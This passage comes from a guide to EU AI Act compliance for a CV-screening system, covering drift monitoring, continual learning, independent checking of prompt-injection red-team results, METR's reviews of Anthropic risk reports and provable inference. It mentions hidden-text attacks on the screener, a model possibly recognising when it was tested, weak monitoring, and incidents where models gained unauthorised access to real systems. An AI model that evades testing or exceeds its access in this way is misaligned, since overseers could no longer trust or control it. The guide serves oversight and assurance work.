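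The company should repeat the full set of tests on the new version, because a small sample might miss the kind of weakness that appeared here. If the new version passes every test, the company has good grounds for recording that the update doesn't affect compliance. A provider with a notified body's certificate must also report any change that could affect compliance to that body, which decides whether to carry out a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate.

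Suppliers of online models sometimes change a model without changing its name. The company should require advance notice in its written agreement and use a fixed version where the supplier offers one. It can also run a few hundred stored applications through the model every day and investigate if more marks change than usual.

Compressing a model for deployment can change its results even if the training stays the same, because at lower numerical precision the order of additions can affect the answer. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. Such differences are usually too small to matter, but they can move an applicant close to the cut-off across it.

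### Monitoring and re-evaluation

Performance can also decline while the system stays the same, because the inputs or the right answers change. This is called drift. For example, employers may start to want a qualification that was rare when recruiters labelled the training data.

ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft on statistical methods separates what a provider must do ("shall") from what it recommends ("should"):

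| Stage | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | If the provider assesses a change of arithmetic or software, it considers each affected operation and any reordered calculations | Check that the change doesn't break the thresholds |
| Operation, fixed network | Regularly collect representative data and test against the original thresholds, at a frequency based on risk | |
| Operation, learning network | Test each updated network on both new and earlier data, and record the results | |
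| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original validation and the later checks; document how the network and its domain have changed | Use data that represent the domain as it is now |
| Retirement | | Make a final assessment to inform the design of a replacement |

The first row is surprisingly weak, because a provider could compress its network, skip the tests and still comply with the draft, although it would have trouble showing the consistent performance that Article 15 requires. The draft also doesn't require a re-evaluation unless the system's life cycle includes one. The company should schedule one, perhaps every year and after any large change in its customers.

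Article 72 of the Act makes monitoring a legal duty and covers all the technical requirements, not only robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the screening company, those systems could include software that writes applicants' cover letters and makes them more alike.

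The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template, three months before the requirements apply to Annex III systems. The company shouldn't wait for the template, because it needs its customers' agreement to collect the data.

Suitable applicants marked unsuitable are the hardest errors to monitor, because recruiters rarely open their files. One solution is to have recruiters judge a random sample of the files marked unsuitable. In the original test, 60 (4%) of the 1,500 applications marked unsuitable were suitable, so a monthly sample of 500 would contain about 20 suitable applications. If recall fell from 85% to 80% and nothing else changed, it would contain about 26, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over three months, the figures would be 60 and 79, a difference that chance is much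 less likely to produce. At three minutes a file, the sample takes 25 hours of recruiters' time each month.

The plan should specify what the company will do if a result is bad, because an authority cannot check a promise to "monitor performance regularly". For example, the company might investigate if a quarterly sample contains more than 72 suitable applicants, and withdraw the version if a full test confirms that recall has fallen below its minimum.

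### Systems that keep learning

A new conformity assessment after every retraining would be impractical, so Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system if the provider determined them in advance and described them under point 2(f) of Annex IV. A description such as "the system improves with use" is too vague to qualify. The provider should state which data the system learns from, how often it retrains, which parts can change, what results a new version must achieve and how to restore the old one. A change outside those limits would need a new decision on whether it is a substantial modification.

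The company should compare each new version with the version that passed the original assessment. If it compares each one only with the previous month's version and accepts a one-point loss in recall each time, recall could fall from 85% to 73% in a year without any version failing a check.

Article 15(4) requires the provider to address feedback loops, and the original accuracy test shows how one could start. Applicants aged 50 or over made up 80 of the 400 suitable applicants (20.0%), but only 60 of the 340 whom the system found (17.6%). If the system retrains only on the files recruiters open, it learns from data in which suitable older applicants are already underrepresented, and the next version may find even fewer.

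The random sample of rejected files can correct this. Suppose recruiters judge a random 5% of these files, and the company counts each one 20 times in the training data. On average, the sample contains 3 of the 60 missed applicants, one of them aged 50 or over. Counted 20 times, these three represent 60 applicants, 20 of them older, which restores the older group's share to 80 out of 400. Three people are too few to rely on, so the company should combine several months of samples before retraining.

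This correction doesn't remove prejudice in the recruiters' own judgements. The company also needs to compare recall by age group before and after each retraining, using a fixed test set that a separate panel has labelled and that is never used for training. The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. These comparisons are probably the most useful part of the file for such systems.

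### Signs of a weak file

An assessor can find many problems before checking any calculations:

- A threshold has no date, or its date is later than the test.
- Every report is a pass, although the system has been through several versions.
- The tested version differs from the one on sale, or the report doesn't identify the language model.
- Percentages appear without counts or intervals.
- The testers fed clean text straight to the model and bypassed the converter.
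- The only evidence on attacks is the model supplier's system card.
- The list of harmonised standards includes a draft or an ISO/IEC standard that the Commission has never cited.
- Nobody with the authority to stop the sale has accepted the remaining risks.
- The accuracy figure in the instructions for use doesn't match any signed report.

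## Having red-team results checked independently

The screening company assesses its own conformity, so the people who plan the attacks, judge them and report the results may all work for the business that wants to sell the system. They can make a result look better in several ways without writing anything false.

Testers can lower the reported success rate by stopping early. In the company's test of written assessments, the judge counted successes on 8 of the 50 goals, and about 19% of the attempts at those eight succeeded. With 5 attempts per goal instead of 20, the testers would probably have found only about five of the eight. The company could then have reported success on 10% of the goals instead of 16%.

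A company can also report only its best test. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time, twice the company's limit. A batch of 100 attempts will contain no successes about 13% of the time. A company that runs ten batches has a 76% chance of getting at least one with no successes, which it can advertise as "100 attacks, none successful". Trying several automated judges and keeping the most lenient one has a similar effect.

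Mistakes can also mislead. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found a small mistake when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. The report cited a staff survey as evidence that Anthropic's models were not close to automating research, but counted one missing answer as negative.

### Attestations and the work behind them

An attestation is a signed statement, based on a review of evidence, that something meets specified requirements. The international vocabulary for conformity assessment, ISO/IEC 17000, classifies attestations by who makes them. A first-party attestation comes from the supplier, as with the EU declaration of conformity that the screening company signs. A second-party attestation comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a large employer that tests the system before buying it. A third-party attestation comes from a body that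 is independent of both, although the supplier usually pays for it.

These terms don't tell a reader how much work the outsider did. "Independently checked" could refer to any of three jobs.

In a records review, an outsider recalculates the rates from the logs and rejudges a sample of the outputs. This can find miscounts and lenient judging, but not attacks that nobody tried. It takes days rather than weeks.

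An outsider can watch the provider's testers or repeat their attacks, which also shows whether the logs describe the right version and settings. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises developers to document their test settings so that others can reproduce the results. The results are unlikely to match exactly, because language models' output is partly random. In Anthropic's test with altered CVs, 30 of 4,000 attempts succeeded. If an outsider reran 400 of the failed attempts, up to about 3 new successes would be unsurprising, but 12 would suggest that the version, the settings or the scoring had changed.

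**Running new attacks** is the only job that tests whether the provider's attackers were good enough. Adaptive attackers, for example, broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. This job is also the most expensive, and its result depends on the outside tester's skill.

The company should buy both a review of its records and a short round of new attacks, because a review alone could confirm that the company counted its results correctly without revealing that its original attacks were weak.

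### Who can do the work

| Form | Competence | Independence and cost | What the final statement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited laboratory (ISO/IEC 17025) | Carrying out a defined test method | Provider pays; cheapest where a standard method exists | This version gave these results under this method |
| Inspection body (ISO/IEC 17020) | Examining a product or process with professional judgement | Provider usually pays; cost depends on the time needed | The product met the requirements when the body examined it |
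| Product certification body (ISO/IEC 17065) | Applying a certification scheme | Provider pays, often for repeat checks too | The product meets the scheme's requirements |
| Verification body (ISO/IEC 17029) | Checking a claim against evidence | Provider usually pays; moderate if the records are good | The evidence supports the claim |
| Accountancy firm (ISAE 3000) | Sampling records and tracing figures to their source | Provider pays; strict professional rules, often high fees | The firm gives reasonable or limited assurance about the reported information |
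| Government institute | Attacking advanced models | Public money; chooses its own priorities | A finding, usually without a certificate |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Research on advanced models | Donations, grants or fees; needs the company's cooperation | A reasoned opinion |
| Benchmark consortium | Running the same test on many systems | Members pay, and may include companies it tests | A score on that test |

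ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, has two levels of assurance that are easy to confuse. For reasonable assurance, the firm makes a positive statement, for instance that the reported success rate is correct in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, and the firm says only that it found nothing to suggest the rate is wrong. A customer who sees "assurance report" in a brochure should check which level the report gives.

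A verification body or an accountancy firm is a good choice for checking the screening company's records. Either may not know whether the attacks were any good, so the company also needs specialists in prompt injection. A government institute would have the expertise but is unlikely to prioritise a CV screener.

To accredit a laboratory or certifier, a national accreditation body assesses whether it is competent for particular tasks and lists those tasks in a public scope. Accreditation for testing network security does not show that a laboratory can attack a language model, so the company should check whether the scope names jailbreak or prompt-injection testing and ask which method the accreditation covers.

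A certificate for an AI management system does not replace an independent check of red-team results. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so it doesn't confirm an attack success rate. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems.

Two documents could eventually make outside checks more uniform: prEN 18285, a European framework for assessing the conformity of AI, and ISO/IEC 42007, guidance on developing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Portail Qualité listed both as under development in July 2026. Until they are finished, a certifier may use a scheme it wrote itself, so the company should read that scheme before paying for a certificate.

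### METR's reviews of unpublished evidence

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but keeps some of the evidence confidential. METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to unpublished material. The reviews deal with catastrophic risks, which are very different from the risks of CV screening, but a provider can learn from how METR obtained the evidence and what it concluded.

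In a 2025 pilot, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. The documents included a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, so METR could compare its own criticisms with those of insiders. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's main reported disagreement was that the model may have recognised when it was being tested, which would weaken the results.

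The review that found the miscounted survey answer also criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the report didn't have enough evidence to show this. METR based its conclusion partly on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently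 ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly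 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for that study, to avoid helping other AI developers. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasons for it. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

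METR repeatedly accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it. That would be a problem for a provider under Article 15, because its file has to demonstrate compliance. The screening company should ask its reviewer separately whether the claim is true and whether the evidence in the file is enough to show it.

### Organising the check

The company should begin with a claim precise enough for the outsider to refute. Suppose it repairs the PDF converter, releases version 3.3 and repeats the test of written assessments with 2,000 attempts. It records 10 successes, or 0.5%, and claims that at most 1% of attempts with hidden text produce a false statement about an applicant. The claim covers the whole system when it handles English-language applications for office jobs.

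Next, the company has to freeze the version being tested. It calculates a hash, a kind of checksum, for the converter, the system prompt, the attack set and the logs, and gives these hashes to the outsider before work begins. It can't hash a rented language model whose files it doesn't hold, so it needs the supplier to provide a fixed version and confirm in writing that nothing changed during the test.

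The outsider needs the full logs, the settings and the judge's instructions, and should be able to speak to the testers without their managers present. To run new attacks, it also needs to know how the defences work. Anthropic gives METR much more access than this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The screening company can also protect customer data by using invented CVs for the attack tests.

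Payment is a common source of conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for this work, although Scripps News notes that AI companies give it model access and tokens (usage credits). METR still needs the companies' goodwill to do its research.

Other business between the two parties also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. The screening company should agree a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result, and shouldn't hire anyone who helped build the defences. It should also disclose the fee arrangement and any other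 contracts in the final report.

The company and the outsider have to agree on how to handle dangerous details before the outsider finds any. Applicants could use a hidden instruction that works, so the outsider should give it to the company at once and publish the type of attack and its success rate, but not the text. The complete record should still be available to the market surveillance authority.

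The right to publish is often the hardest term to negotiate. According to Reuters, Anthropic now has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR's team works separately from the rest of its staff.

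Apollo Research, another evaluator, has agreed different terms with OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Apollo's report should identify any part that relies on OpenAI's attestation rather than independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

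A report also needs a sentence on redactions, even if there were none. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four AI companies, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

The final statement for the screening system might read like this, with invented results:

> Between 3 and 21 May 2027, we checked version 3.3 of the screening system, with the components and hashes listed in the annex. The provider claims that at most 1% of attempts with hidden text produce a false statement about an applicant. We read all 10 recorded successes and a random sample of 475 of the 1,990 recorded failures, and found no errors. Two testers who knew the defences then spent 80 hours each on new attacks. Of their 1,200 attempts, 7 succeeded (0.6%). These results support the claim for English-language applications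 for office jobs. We did not test other languages or other kinds of attack. The provider paid a fixed fee and required no redactions. This statement expires on 21 May 2028, or earlier if any listed component changes.

The expiry date is a compromise. Applicants' attacks will change even if the system doesn't, and a year is a long time for a defence against prompt injection. The company could shorten the period or add a smaller round of new attacks every few months.

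### How many records to recheck

If a share p of the provider's records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one error is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or just over 95%. Reading 59 assessments at three minutes each takes about three hours, so even a small provider has no good reason to skip this check.

But 59 records are too few to check a low success rate. The company recorded 10 successes in 2,000 attempts. If 11 of the 1,990 recorded failures were really successes, the total would be 21 and the rate would exceed 1%. A reviewer who read 59 of the recorded failures would have only about a 28% chance of finding at least one of these 11 errors. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to read about 475, which is why the invented statement gives 475. Reading that many takes about 24 hours.

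The reviewer should also read every recorded success, because there are few and they show whether the judge understood the goals. The company and the reviewer need to agree in advance what happens after an error. One error in 59 records gives an estimated error rate of 1.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. A sensible rule would be to enlarge the sample after one error and recheck everything after a second.

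The reviewer has to choose the sample, and only after receiving the hash of the complete log. Otherwise the provider could select easy records or change the chosen ones. Random sampling also needs a complete log, because the reviewer can't draw a record that the provider left out. The provider can number every run consecutively when it starts, including runs that crash. The reviewer can then compare the log with the language-model supplier's bills. If the log shows 2,000 attempts and the bills show usage for 2,600, the provider has to explain the other 600.

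Preparing records for outside review can reveal some that a company has unintentionally missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered that set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation, and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

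### External evaluation under the EU code of practice

Model makers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they meet their duties under the Act, including those in Article 55. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commits signatories to testing models with systemic risk themselves and to having qualified independent evaluators test them too.

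The chapter lets a signatory do without an external evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early but found no one qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a signatory may fail to find one because it offers too little access or no right to publish. The AI Office should therefore ask what terms the signatory offered.

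The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) also analyses a measure in the code that requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Another measure requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The screening company isn't bound by the code but could divide responsibilities the same way. Someone responsible for assurance could then hire the outside reviewer, so the head of testing wouldn't choose who checks the tests.

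Like a system card, an external evaluation of the model can't replace a check of the finished system. The company should still ask its supplier for the evaluator's report, which may describe weaknesses that the system card leaves out.

### Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A reviewer who receives logs has to trust that the stated model produced them. Trusted hardware can reduce the need for that trust. Some processors and graphics cards have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. A test could use it like this:

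1. The chip calculates hashes of the model and the test software as they load.
2. It signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The reviewer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the agreed version.
4. The test software runs inside the protected area and signs its log.

The chip's signed message, which engineers call an attestation, records only which software was running, and no person has judged the result. The reviewer also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, which researchers have broken on several products.

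A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the chip. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves a particular language model generated a particular reply. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's parameters, then produces a proof for each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the parameters.

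Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) takes up about 19 megabytes and can be checked in about 17 seconds. These figures are for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that generating the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-card time as processing the same text normally. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

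Producing and checking proofs for every applicant would take too much computing time, but a test is manageable. At FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens a second, one graphics card could prove 2,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in a little over five hours. Checking the proofs would take about nine and a half hours.

The technical limits are a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and a CV, system prompt and written assessment would often exceed that together. It works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token, and only with integer arithmetic and no random choice of words. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with floating-point arithmetic matched the provable model's top choice at every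 position. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that a supplier has switched models. The fast checking program also has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with a formally verified one on every test proof.

The best use of a proof is that an outside tester could confirm that the model it attacked is the one customers receive. Even a perfect proof would cover only the step from prompt to reply, so it couldn't show that the converter passed on the hidden text, that the judge scored the reply correctly or that the attacks were any good. It also wouldn't reveal failed tests the company left out.

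### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

The argument for making independent checks compulsory is that the provider assesses its own system and profits from a good result, while applicants and employers bear the risk. An applicant can't inspect the screening system or choose another, and an employer can rarely tell whether hidden text affected a shortlist.

Voluntary checks also let the company set the important terms. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Six AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed an agreement with the White House to accept independent reviews, but thezvi argues that OpenAI's current arrangement falls short of its chief executive's promise to give evaluators employee-level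 access. Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware compare private auditors with accountants who have conflicts of interest and want states to regulate instead.

The most common objection is cost, which is a fair concern for small providers. The check in the invented statement would take about 24 hours of reading and 160 hours of attacks. At €150 an hour, that is about €28,000, before any repeat test. A company with 200 customers could easily afford this, but one with five might not. The law could make the duty depend on how many people a system affects, and have the check start with a review of the records, which costs far less than new attacks.

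Companies also worry that an outsider could leak trade secrets or working attacks. Banks already accept resident examiners from their regulators, a comparison Anthropic itself makes. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams deal with most of the risk. These measures don't help the public judge the evidence, as the redactions in METR's November study show, so a compulsory scheme should give the authority the unredacted report.

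The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security practitioner Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company and that whatever they don't read will go unmentioned. John Strand, who runs a security firm, welcomes the same arrangement and hopes it becomes standard. Krell is right about broad claims such as "the company manages its risks well". But two people can check a narrow claim about 2,000 numbered attempts in a few days by examining a random sample and calculating what they might have missed. Developing new attacks still takes rare skills, so immediately requiring them for every high-risk system would probably produce many weak tests.

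The most serious objection is that weak tests lead to false assurance. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature where companies make no structured claims and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. She is writing about the loss of human control over AI, where a certificate could easily mean very little. Hidden text in a CV is a much easier case, since a program can check whether a mark changed. But the same problem arises if a certifier signs a general statement that the system is "secure" or "robust". A compulsory scheme should therefore prohibit such statements and require the certifier to name the claim, the version, the attacks it tried and the date the result expires.
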